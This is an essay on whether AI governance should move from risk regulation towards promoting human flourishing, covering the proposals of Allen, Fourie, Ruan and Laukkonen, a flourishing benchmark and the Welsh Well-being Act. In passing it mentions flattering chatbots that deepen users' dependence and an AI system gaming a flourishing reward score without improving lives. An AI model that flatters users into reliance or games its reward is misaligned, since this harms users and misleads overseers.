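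In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He had read Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks the offer is closer to 85. In this analogy, the only safe course is to stop. Even if dangerous models were still six generations away, waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 84 days.

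The comparison is fair about the size of Anthropic's offer, but less fair about slowing down in general. Slowing down makes it easier to stop in time when a danger becomes visible shortly before the harm occurs. The danger was visible for about six weeks before the Hugging Face attack. With CFCs, there was no visible sign of danger for decades, so slowing down would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

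## What governing for human flourishing would mean

Precaution, resilience and slower development are all meant to prevent or limit damage. A government could succeed at all three without people's lives going well. Some critics of risk-based regulation therefore want AI policy to aim at flourishing, which means a life or a society going well as a whole.

Suppose a student lets a chatbot write all her university essays. She is cheerful, she gets the essays she asks for, and her degree leads to a well-paid job. But she never learns to work out an argument for herself, and when she later wants to learn, she finds it very hard.

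| Standard | What matters | How the student is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | How she feels | Well |
| Preference satisfaction | Whether she gets what she wants | Well, until she wants to argue for herself |
| Wealth | What she earns and owns | Well |
| Absence of harm | Whether anything has damaged her | Well, unless missed learning counts as damage |
| Flourishing | Whether her life is going well as a whole | Worse than she could be |

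Most accounts of flourishing include happiness and enough money to live on. What they deny is that either is sufficient.

### Theories of a good life

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that living well is an activity, not a feeling or a possession. He thought reason distinguishes human beings, so a good life consists of using it well, with virtues such as courage and justice, over a whole lifetime. Wealth could not be the goal, because people want money for the sake of something else. He accepted that luck matters, since nobody lives well without friends and some property. He also defended slavery, and only a few free men could have led the life he thought best. His example shows the danger of letting one person define the good life for everybody.

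The economist Amartya Sen asked what people are able to do, and left more of the choice to them. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving eat equally little, but only the one who is fasting could eat. Sen calls the real freedom to do or be something a capability. Income is a poor guide to capability, because a disabled person may need more money than others to get around. People's own reports can also mislead, because those who have always had little may learn to expect little. Sen cited a survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine, in which nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent. Only about one widow in forty did, although widows were generally worse off.

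The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, friendship and other ties to people, play, and control over one's surroundings. She argues that a government owes everyone a minimum of each, and can't make up for too little of one with more of another. Sen declined to fix a list because he thought each society should choose its own through public discussion.

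"Capability" in this sense belongs to people, whereas a model capability is something an AI model can do. Greater model capability can increase or reduce human capability. A better translation model lets a migrant talk to a doctor, but students may become less able to write as essay-writing models improve.

Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, wanted a version that researchers could measure. He defines flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good, and his surveys cover six domains: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning and purpose, character, close relationships, and financial security. According to *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026), he treats the first five as valuable in themselves and financial security as a means to them. A $43.4 million study now uses this approach to follow about 200,000 people in 22 countries.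 VanderWeele's measures rely entirely on what people say about themselves, so they are open to the problem Sen found in Bengal.

### Allen and colleagues' plan

The fullest plan for governing AI this way comes from a group led by the Harvard political philosopher Danielle Allen. In January 2024, they objected that the EU's AI Act had no strategy for "tracking and pre-empting potentially novel harms" from more powerful systems. They were working from an early version of the Act's list of uses. The Code of Practice has since filled part of that gap with instructions for companies to look for unlisted risks.

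Their plan rests on one main proposition and three that follow from it:

1. Technology ought to advance human flourishing.
2. People can't flourish without autonomy. They need protection from interference, and they also need to govern their own lives and share in governing their society.
3. Autonomy requires democratic values, because everyone lives under shared rules and should have a say in them.
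4. Autonomy also requires an economic basis. People need a place in the productive economy, which gives them power as well as income.

The fourth proposition would rule out a future in which AI does the work and people live comfortably on payments from the state. That future is close to the milder outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

From these propositions, Allen and colleagues derive six tasks for government:

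| Task | Examples of what they recommend |
|---|---|
| Block and mitigate harm | Enforce existing rights and discrimination law; have a board certify low-risk apps |
| See and master emergent model capabilities | License companies that develop frontier models; test the models; set conditions for release |
| Block bad actors | Develop tools that authenticate content; share information about security incidents between countries |
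| Steer toward public goods | Pay for research into uses such as personalised teaching and protection against fraud |
| Build human capital | Bring more engineers and ethicists into government; expect science graduates to do a period of public service |
| Strengthen democracy | Adopt ranked-choice or approval voting; build digital tools for public participation |

Preventing harm is only one of the six tasks, but tracking new model capabilities and blocking bad actors are also mostly about danger, so half of the plan would look familiar to a risk regulator. The aim of flourishing makes most difference in the other half. The AI Act, for example, classes software that grades pupils as high-risk and requires its maker to test it. Allen and colleagues would also want the government to ask whether AI could provide a good tutor for pupils who have none, and to fund one if no company would.

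A new AI regulatory body would license frontier developers and coordinate existing agencies. Each agency would have an office of technical and ethics staff. The Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security would test models independently, which would require publicly owned computing power. For international governance, Allen and colleagues suggest an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency and another body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets policy against money laundering.

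This arrangement is also their answer to the dispute between people who worry about present harms, such as biased software, and people who worry about future catastrophes. They call this dispute a problem of organisation rather than philosophy, since existing agencies can handle present harms while the new body watches for emerging ones. That is sensible, although the two groups would still compete for money and legislators' attention.

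The plan is less original on unforeseen harms. It looks for them using tests, licences and conditions for release, which are tools of risk regulation. But it searches more widely, because it treats threats to democratic stability and to people's economic power as risks in their own right. These include interaction risks that testing a single model tends to miss.

Allen and colleagues based several of their recommendations on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. According to the abstract of their 2025 journal version, they make 17 recommendations and still call for "transformative investments" in public goods, government staff and democracy.

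### Deciding, building and evaluating

Three later proposals are narrower, applying a similar aim to how a government responds to an AI system, how a company trains a model, and whether an organisation keeps using one.

In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) proposes that governments hold a structured public discussion that starts from what people need rather than what the system might do wrong. Suppose an education ministry is considering an AI tutor. Policymakers first settle the rules and choose the participants. Parents, pupils, developers and experts who don't work for the developer then discuss whether the tutor would expand people's capabilities and opportunities, using the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as health, education and decent work, as starting points. For each topic, they record their arguments and a judgement on a scale from "clearly constrains"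 to "clearly enables". The policymakers then decide and publish their reasons, along with any remaining disagreements.

Willem Fourie of Stellenbosch University uses "capability" more narrowly than Sen, whose term covers both conditions inside a person, such as health and knowledge, and opportunities in the person's surroundings. Fourie calls only the internal conditions capabilities. The discussion deliberately produces no score, and Fourie means it to complement laws like the AI Act. As Fourie admits, the discussion would almost certainly take a lot of time. The tutor might have changed before the participants finished.

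"Positive alignment" concerns how companies build AI models. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and it has so far mostly aimed at preventing harm. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) compares this focus to twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on mental illness before some researchers began to study what makes lives go well. The paper, written partly by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that current safety training steers a model away from bad answers but leaves a huge range of answers that are merely "not-unsafe".

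Developers would add training examples of wise and helpful behavior, instead of only filtering out toxic ones, and test models for good outcomes as well as failures. Training on users' preferences isn't enough, because people may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to understanding. A model built this way might ask a student for her own outline before helping with her essay.

She might reasonably find that annoying, and Laukkonen and colleagues take the danger of paternalism seriously. They want users and communities to choose what a system should help them become, and some users could still choose one that just follows instructions. They also don't pick a single theory of well-being, so pleasure, satisfied desires, goods such as friendship, and virtue would all count.

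Their most interesting claim about unforeseen harms is that positive aims may carry over to situations that no prohibition covers. Lists of forbidden behavior get harder to complete as models act more independently, whereas a model that really aimed at its users' good might avoid a new kind of harm without a rule against it. This is plausible, but a mistaken idea of what is good for people would carry over to new situations too. Their main support for the claim is a comparison with psychology, where they cite evidence that positive methods can reduce symptoms of illness.

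Ruan and colleagues want organisations to measure what AI does to flourishing and compare it with the cost. Two of them work at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and the third at WTW, a consulting and insurance broking company. They use six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. "Spiritual" includes non-religious meaning and purpose, and "planetary" covers the state of the natural world. Their "return on flourishing" is

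RoF = ΔF / C

where ΔF is the change in flourishing, a weighted average of the six dimensions, and C is the cost. In an invented example, a company spends $2 million on AI and scores each dimension out of 100.

| Dimension | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| Emotional | 65 | 66 | +1 |
| Financial | 60 | 78 | +18 |
| Relational | 70 | 58 | −12 |
| Spiritual | 62 | 59 | −3 |
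| Planetary | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Whether the return is positive depends on the weights the company chooses. With equal weights, flourishing rises by one point, so the return is half a point per million dollars. If relationships count twice as much as each of the others, flourishing falls by about 0.9 points and the return is negative.

Ruan and colleagues know this and don't let a positive return settle the matter. An organisation should normally go ahead only if five conditions hold:

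- The return is positive compared with what would have happened without the AI.
- No important dimension falls below a minimum agreed in advance.
- No affected group suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result survives reasonable changes in weights, measures and time periods.
- No feasible alternative would do better.

With a minimum of 60 for relationships, the company in the example would have to redesign its system. Comparing the results with what would otherwise have happened also matters, because the simple formula compares only conditions before and after. If a recession made everyone poorer, the formula would attribute that loss to the AI.

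They suggest trying the method in a company that introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs, one unit after another over a year, so that the later units serve as a comparison. They had not yet tested the method in the field when they published it in August 2026. They also hope that a decline in flourishing could give early warning of harms that technical tests miss, including, in principle, harms that nobody had described. But a rise in loneliness would show only that something was wrong, and someone would still have to find out whether AI was the cause.

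### Scoring models for flourishing

Researchers have scored AI models on human flourishing, but they scored the models' answers, not the lives of the people who use them. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions. About 70% have a fixed answer, and many of these come from existing exams in subjects such as anatomy, philosophy and world religions. The rest ask for advice on realistic problems. Other AI models grade the advice in the role of an expert, such as a financial professional. They may also grade it on other dimensions of flourishing that it touches. For example, an answer about retirement savings that mentions talking to one's family can earn a score for relationships.

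Gloo, an American technology company that serves churches and other Christian organisations, directed the research. The benchmark uses VanderWeele's six domains and adds a seventh, faith and spirituality. VanderWeele had treated religious community as a route to flourishing, not a component of it.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven scores, so one low score pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average. None of the 28 models reached the target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". OpenAI's o3 came first with 72. It scored 43 for faith, and leaving faith out would raise its total to 78. On average, the models scored 81 for finances and 35 for faith.

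Much of the difference between models comes from the exam questions, which have fixed answers. On the exam questions about character, o3 scored 80 and Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, scored 9. For advice about character, they scored 91 and 85. Either the small model gives nearly as good advice as the large one, or the graders can't tell good advice from advice that sounds good. One of the graders was an OpenAI model, and Hilliard and colleagues had not yet established whether it favoured other OpenAI models. An answer that only refers the user elsewhere gets the same minimum score as a harmful one, though "see a doctor" is sometimes the right advice.

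These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. More importantly, the benchmark measures how well a model answers questions about good lives, not whether people live better after using it. The student's chatbot could give excellent advice about the value of learning and still write her essays. The benchmark also does not cover job losses or risks that appear only when models operate at scale.

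An experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which Ruan and colleagues describe, comes closer to what a government would need to know. The researchers gave people chatbots for three weeks, some more flattering than others. People who had the more flattering chatbots ended up less satisfied with talking to people face to face and more likely to go back to the chatbot. Three weeks is short, but the researchers measured the effects on people rather than the chatbots' answers.

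### Well-being as a legal duty in Wales

Wales has had a broad aim of this kind in law since 2015. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act sets seven goals: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities and a vibrant culture in which the Welsh language thrives. Councils, health boards, fire services and other listed public bodies must set objectives and do as much as they can towards these goals. They must meet present needs without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs. They must also think long term, prevent problems, coordinate their aims, cooperate with others and involve the people affected.

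A Welsh health board wanting to buy an AI scan reader would therefore have to think about more than the tool's error rate. It might consider whether doctors would lose the skill of reading scans, and what patients thought. The company that made the tool would have no duties under the Act, which binds only public bodies.

Legislators can revise what the goals mean. In April 2024, another law replaced "decent work" with "fair work" in the definition of a prosperous Wales, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2025).

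The Commissioner advises public bodies and can formally review what they do. A body must take reasonable steps to follow a review's recommendations, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to achieve the same end. The Auditor General examines how well public bodies apply the Act when they set and pursue objectives. There is little other enforcement. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review by members of the Welsh parliament, reports evidence that nobody has successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. Attempts to use it against fast-food outlets in planning cases failed. A legal scholar told the committee that courts could probably enforce some of the duties, but these govern how a body reaches a decision, not what it decides.

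After ten years, the results are mixed. The Auditor General found that the Act had changed conversations and some long-term planning, but that it "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended". The committee reached much the same view. It heard that public bodies mostly do the required planning and reporting, but several witnesses complained that process had come before results. One council said preparing the local assessment and plan takes up nearly half of each five-year cycle. Few of the nearly 350 citizens who took part in the inquiry knew much about the Act, though they liked its aims once somebody explained them.

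The figures for well-being itself are mixed too. The Welsh Government's *Wellbeing of Wales Report 2025* made 20 assessments of progress towards national milestones, and half showed an improvement since 2015. But life satisfaction and anxiety among adults were getting worse, and the health service had cut funding for prevention, according to BBC News' *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*. None of this shows what the Act achieved, because nobody knows how Wales would have fared without it, and the period included Brexit, a pandemic and a sharp rise in living costs.

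A lack of money may explain some of the disappointment. One witness pointed out that the Commissioner gets £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, or roughly £1 for every £19,000. An accounting rule also stops the office from carrying over reserves to pay for its formal reviews.

Witnesses disagreed about whether stricter enforcement would help. Many complained that the Act has no "teeth". Others, including the group representing Welsh health boards, feared that public bodies would cooperate less and concentrate on proving they had complied. The committee recommended that the next government consider letting the Commissioner take public bodies to court, and it wants any changes to the Act in place before the 2030 election.

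## Whether governance should shift from risk to flourishing

The Welsh Act gives public bodies an aim but leaves the ordinary rules on safety in place. Some people who write about AI want a similar addition, and others write as if flourishing should take over from risk. Their reasons fit together into one argument:

1. To call something a harm already assumes a view of what is good for people.
2. Watching whether people are doing well can reveal a harm that nobody has named, whatever its cause.
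3. Preventing listed harms does not by itself produce the benefits that justify having AI.
4. Governments may legitimately pursue flourishing.

So flourishing should be the governing aim of AI policy.

Each of the four claims is at least partly true, but it is hard to hold the first and the last together.

### Agreeing about harm without agreeing about the good

Rules against harm contain views about what is good. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that AI models refuse to explain how to build a bomb but may help somebody run a factory farm more efficiently. Allowing help with the farm implies a judgment about how much animals matter, although it looks like an ordinary safety decision. OpenAI's criterion for severe harm counts deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, so the loss of millions of friendships would not be severe unless it also killed or gravely injured people or cost a great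 deal of money.

But people can agree about many harms without sharing a view of the good life. A nun and a poker player probably have very different ideas of how to live, but neither wants the water supply poisoned. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that people can agree more easily on what a model should not do than on what flourishing is. They compare this to an ethical theory that puts reducing pain ahead of promoting higher goods, partly because pain is more immediate and more universal. Legislators can therefore ban what nearly every view condemns without deciding which view is right.

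That works well for poison and power cuts but much less well for slow harms. Suppose a widower talks to a companion app every evening, says he is happy, and has stopped seeing his brother. To say whether the app has harmed him, we have to decide whether a brother's company is worth anything beyond the contentment it brings, and the nun and the poker player may well disagree about that. So the claim that harm assumes a view of the good matters in practice mainly for the dangers that risk regulation handles worst.

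### A slow fall in a survey

A survey of how people are doing could in principle give the early warning that Ruan and colleagues hope for, because it doesn't need a list of hazards. Similarly, a nurse can find that a patient has a fever before anyone knows which infection he has.

Suppose a country asks 2,000 adults each year to rate their relationships from 0 to 10, and the answers have a standard deviation of 2. About 200 of them use companion chatbots heavily, which lowers their ratings by an average of 0.3 points a year. Nobody else's ratings change, so the national average falls by 0.03 points a year. Because samples vary by chance, statisticians would normally ignore a fall of less than about 0.12 points (1.96 × 2 × √(2/2,000)).

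| | All 2,000 people | The 200 heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| True fall after 1 year | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| True fall after 2 years | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| True fall after 5 years | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Smallest fall that stands out from chance | about 0.12 | about 0.39 |

The fall probably wouldn't show in the national average before the fifth year, and even then there would be about a one-in-three chance of missing it. An analyst who looked at heavy users separately would probably see it in the second year. But that would require a survey question about chatbots, which someone would include only if they already suspected chatbots of causing harm. A survey of 20,000 people could probably detect the national fall in two years without that question, but it would cost much more.

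It still wouldn't identify the cause. Rents might have risen in the same years, or more people might have started working from home. Even the figures for heavy users could mislead, because people whose relationships are already failing may turn to chatbots. Ruan and colleagues therefore want experiments in which some people don't use AI at all. Many existing studies only compare one way of using a chatbot with another.

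They also accept that surveys are too slow and costly to follow fast changes, so they would add data that organisations already collect, such as sickness absence. These figures arrive sooner but are ambiguous. For example, greater use of a counselling service may mean that people are more distressed or that the service has become easier to get into.

Life satisfaction surveys would not warn of sudden disasters. Satisfaction could reach a record high the day before attackers shut down a country's hospitals. Surveys would not have revealed the damage from CFCs either, since people enjoyed their refrigerators for decades while the gases depleted the ozone layer.

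### Who supplies the benefits

Laukkonen and colleagues compare AI to medicine, where a doctor's job includes promoting health as well as preventing disease. A chatbot can follow every safety rule without making its users any wiser. Ganapini, in *Changing the Narrative around AI*, adds that refusing to use AI also has ethical downsides, for example if fear of the technology delays medical research.

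Even if all this is true, it may not be a reason to change regulation. Cooks make restaurant food taste good because customers pay for it, so hygiene inspectors don't have to. Governments can fund benefits that customers won't pay for, such as basic research. Fourie complains that the AI Act has no mechanism for assessing benefits alongside risks. In its impact assessment for the Act, the Commission listed six problems. Only one concerned missed benefits, and the Commission framed it as a matter of Europe's competitiveness. But Fourie also names EU measures that take a more enabling approach, such as the European Chips Act, so a defender of the AI Act could reply that the EU addresses risks and benefits through separate measures.

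Allen and colleagues answer that markets sometimes reward the wrong things. Chemical companies polluted rivers until regulators made them bear the cost, and social media companies profit from holding people's attention even when this damages young users' mental health. Allen and colleagues want public investment where selling a product is a poor way to provide a benefit, and laws that steer companies towards public goods, but they don't want the state to take over markets.

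Ganapini is more hopeful about markets, and argues that if AI makes workers less skilled and customers poorer, people will eventually stop paying for it, so investors have their own reasons to care about well-being. This seems too hopeful, because a company that sells an essay-writing program keeps the revenue while its users and their future employers suffer the loss of skill. The users may not complain either, since Anthropic found that people tended to rate potentially harmful conversations more favourably than others.

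Regulators have good reason to consider a product's benefits when they decide whether to allow it. Drug regulators, for example, approve cancer treatments with side effects that they would never accept in a cough syrup. Most of the other arguments for shifting governance from risk to flourishing support spending public money well, which governments can do without changing how they regulate.

### Whether the good life is the government's business

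Many liberal philosophers think the state should not take sides on what makes a life good, a view called state neutrality. John Rawls, the best known of them, held that free people will go on disagreeing about religion and the purpose of life, so a government should justify its basic laws by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes several versions of state neutrality. The strictest forbids the state to promote the good unless the people under its authority consent. Another lets the state do so where society has reached a consensus. A third restricts the reasons that officials may give. Under this version, an education ministry could buy AI tutors so that children can later vote and earn a living, but not on the grounds that a life of study is better than a life of surfing.

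The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for a right to "ethical independence". Everybody picks up ideas about how to live from their surroundings, but Dworkin wanted those surroundings to grow out of millions of free choices rather than be designed by a majority. On his view, it would be wrong for a government to tax companion chatbots to push people back towards human friends, even if the tax worked and human friends really are better. Another philosopher, Jeremy Waldron, objected that changing the costs of people's options in this way can be manipulative, and that it insults people by treating them as unable to decide on the merits.

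Perfectionists, who think the state may promote good lives, have several replies. George Sher argues that every government shapes its citizens' preferences, whether it means to or not. This reply applies especially well to AI, because a few companies decide how flattering the most popular chatbots are. If the government stays out, those companies' product managers will do much of the shaping.

Joseph Raz held that autonomy is valuable only when people have worthwhile options, so a state that supports such options helps them run their own lives. He also thought there are many good ways to live and that nobody can combine them all, so a perfectionist state need not favour only one. Another reply is that respecting people does not require treating all their opinions as sound. People can change their minds, and a government that gives them honest reasons treats them as able to think.

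Even a mild subsidy uses tax money, which the state collects by force. Gerald Gaus argued that such coercion always needs a moral justification. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* replies that the coercion is indirect and that the state can justify it.

A rule that chatbots must not deceive their users is easier to defend than a tax on companion apps. Liberals who reject the tax because it steers people towards a particular choice could accept the rule, since it protects people's ability to decide for themselves, whatever they then choose.

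The worry about governments has a basis in practice. Allen and colleagues report that Chinese rules require generative AI services to reflect "socialist core values" and not to undermine social stability. This is also a positive aim for AI, which shows why a government's power to define the good needs limits.

#### Nussbaum's reply

Martha Nussbaum's theory has such limits. In *Creating Capabilities*, she gives governments the urgent task of improving everyone's quality of life, but she measures quality of life by what people are able to do and be. *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum, 2003) explains why this leaves room for disagreement. The Amish, a Christian group in America, think it wrong to take part in politics, but they can still support everyone's right to vote. A law that forced them to vote would violate their beliefs. Nussbaum also keeps her list of ten capabilities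 abstract so that each country can fill in the details, and she hopes that people of different faiths will accept it for their own reasons.

For AI, this would mean making sure that people can find human company without requiring them to seek it. The state would not have failed an adult who could see friends but prefers a chatbot.

Ability is hard to separate from use, however, because people lose abilities they don't practise. A student who always lets a chatbot write for her may end up unable to write. Most states already accept this point for children and make school compulsory. But a government that wanted to preserve a skill among adults might have to push them to use it, which Nussbaum hoped to avoid.

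Philosophers also disagree about whether Nussbaum's list is neutral enough. Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, questions whether any of her ways of choosing the list can support liberal principles. Brooks (2021), in *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?*, thinks capabilities can fit into Rawls's theory. Brooks would follow Amartya Sen in using them to revise the basic goods that Rawls wanted society to distribute fairly, but would use Nussbaum's version of capabilities.

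It therefore seems defensible for governments to pursue flourishing if flourishing means something like Nussbaum's list. But a list that nearly everyone can accept isn't enough to determine whether the widower's app has harmed him. A government would need a fuller view of the good life to decide that, and the liberal objections would then apply again.

### Problems in practice

English hospitals once had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Some left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit. People often cite Goodhart's law in such cases, which says that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target. If a regulator judged companion apps by how lonely users say they feel, the easiest way to improve the score might be to make the app so absorbing that users stop noticing they have no friends.

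Ruan and colleagues' answer is to use several measures, set a minimum for each, and let the people affected help choose the weights. They also say that their method is not a ready-made reward function, the formula that an AI system tries to maximise. Yet they do propose building flourishing into what AI systems aim at:

R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is something like profit or engagement, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights. As AI makes goods abundant, β would approach 1 and flourishing would dominate. This seems the riskiest place to use the measure, since a capable AI system would be much better than a hospital manager at finding ways to raise a score without improving anything. Ruan and colleagues do want trials in real organisations before anyone relies on the method for high-stakes decisions.

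A broad aim is also hard to enforce. A judge can decide whether a company ran a safety test but would struggle to decide whether it had advanced human flourishing. The Welsh Act's poor record in court is consistent with this. One possible reply comes from Nussbaum, who expects legislatures and courts to make abstract entitlements specific. They may do so differently in different countries, as Germany and the United States do with free speech. But constitutional rights mostly bind governments, and judges have had a long time to work out what those rights mean. An AI company that could lose 7% of its turnover needs to know beforehand what counts as a breach. Legislators could solve much of this problem by turning the aim into narrower duties, such as testing for emotional reliance, and enforcing only those.

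Companies could also use promised benefits to excuse risks. A developer might say that its next model will cure cancer and ask regulators to be less strict. Fourie warns of "regulatory gifting", where well-meaning policymakers weaken or redirect regulation to the advantage of the companies they regulate. Fourie's guiding idea is freedom, and OpenAI used the same word in its January 2025 proposals for American AI policy, where it mainly meant "straightforward, predictable rules" and letting developers and users direct the company's tools as they see fit.

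Regulators can ask for evidence of benefits as firmly as they ask for evidence of safety. They can also refuse to let gains of one kind offset losses of another, as Ruan and colleagues do by setting minimums. This is a good rule, but it protects people only if someone other than the company can enforce it.

### Three meanings of "shift"

Even if all four claims in the argument were true, they would show only that flourishing should be one aim of AI policy, not that it should outrank preventing harm. How much this matters depends on what people mean by a shift, and they mean at least three things.

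Hardly anyone wants to replace risk regulation. Ruan and colleagues come closest, because they call flourishing a "primary success criterion" for AI, but they describe their method as a complement to safety assessment. Full replacement would be a mistake, because every objection above applies to it and governments would give up tests for known dangers in exchange for surveys that may not show harm until years later.

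Most advocates want to add flourishing as a second aim. Allen and colleagues keep the EU's four levels of risk, and want policymakers to give opportunities as much attention as harms. Fourie would even deepen the risk-based approach. Ganapini also keeps harm prevention, as do Laukkonen and colleagues. The objection about sudden catastrophes does not apply to these proposals, because the tests and thresholds stay. The objection about courts is much weaker, because the enforceable duties stay too. But the arguments about neutrality, measurement and excuses still apply to the new aim.

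A government that aims both to reduce risk and to promote flourishing must also decide what to do when these aims conflict. For example, a model that is excellent at designing medicines may also be good at designing poisons. One reasonable approach would be to rule out options with too high a risk of catastrophe, then choose among the rest by their benefits. People would still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

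In *Thinking innovatively about the risks of tech innovation*, Andrew Maynard (2016) proposes keeping the word "risk" but defining it as a threat to value. Value includes health, money and the environment, as well as things risk assessments usually omit, such as well-being, deeply held beliefs, cultural identity and a sense of worth. The people who count are those who have something of value that a technology might threaten and are willing to invest in protecting it. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* uses this definition to help explain how some important AI risks end up with nobody in charge of them.

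Asking people what they value helps with unforeseen harms, because people can often say what they would hate to lose without knowing what might take it away. It also avoids much of the neutrality objection, because officials don't need their own theory of the good life.

But nearly anything can threaten something that somebody values. A chatbot that explains evolution may threaten a user's deeply held beliefs, and few liberals would want a regulator to treat that as a risk to reduce. Somebody must still decide which values deserve protection. Asking what people will invest in protecting also favours those with money and organisation. It may miss people who have grown used to having little, like the widows in Sen's Bengal survey.

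The approach would be hard to enforce as it stands. CSER's *Risk innovation*, a summary of a talk by Maynard, calls it "more a mindset than a methodology". If risk means only threats, the approach also does little to produce new benefits. Maynard's Risk Innovation Lab at Arizona State University describes tools that "protect and grow" value, which comes close to making growth in value a second aim.

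### Three harms under each approach

Adding an aim and redefining risk would both keep today's safeguards against a cyberattack, while replacing risk regulation would remove them.

| Harm | Replace risk regulation | Add a second aim | Redefine risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-assisted cyberattack on hospitals | Surveys show the damage only afterwards | Existing tests and safeguards continue. Public money could also pay for AI that finds and repairs flaws | The same tests continue. Officials also consider what else an attack threatens, such as patients' trust |
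| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Surveys may show relationships getting worse, but slowly | Companies test for reliance, and governments also support human company and better products | Users and families say what they fear losing, and somebody takes charge of the problem |
| Gradual loss of human influence | The government tracks whether people still have a say and a place in the economy | The same, alongside risk rules for particular uses | Influence counts as something of value, but nobody may be able to protect it alone |

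A focus on flourishing adds little to what a risk regulator already does about cyberattacks. It adds more for chatbots, because officials have to decide what they want for users before they can tell whether a popular product is harming them.

Whether a government recognizes the third harm depends most on how it defines flourishing. In the milder future that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, people might rate their happiness, health and financial security highly. A government that tracked only those ratings would see nothing wrong, but it would see a failure if it used Allen and colleagues' standard of autonomy.
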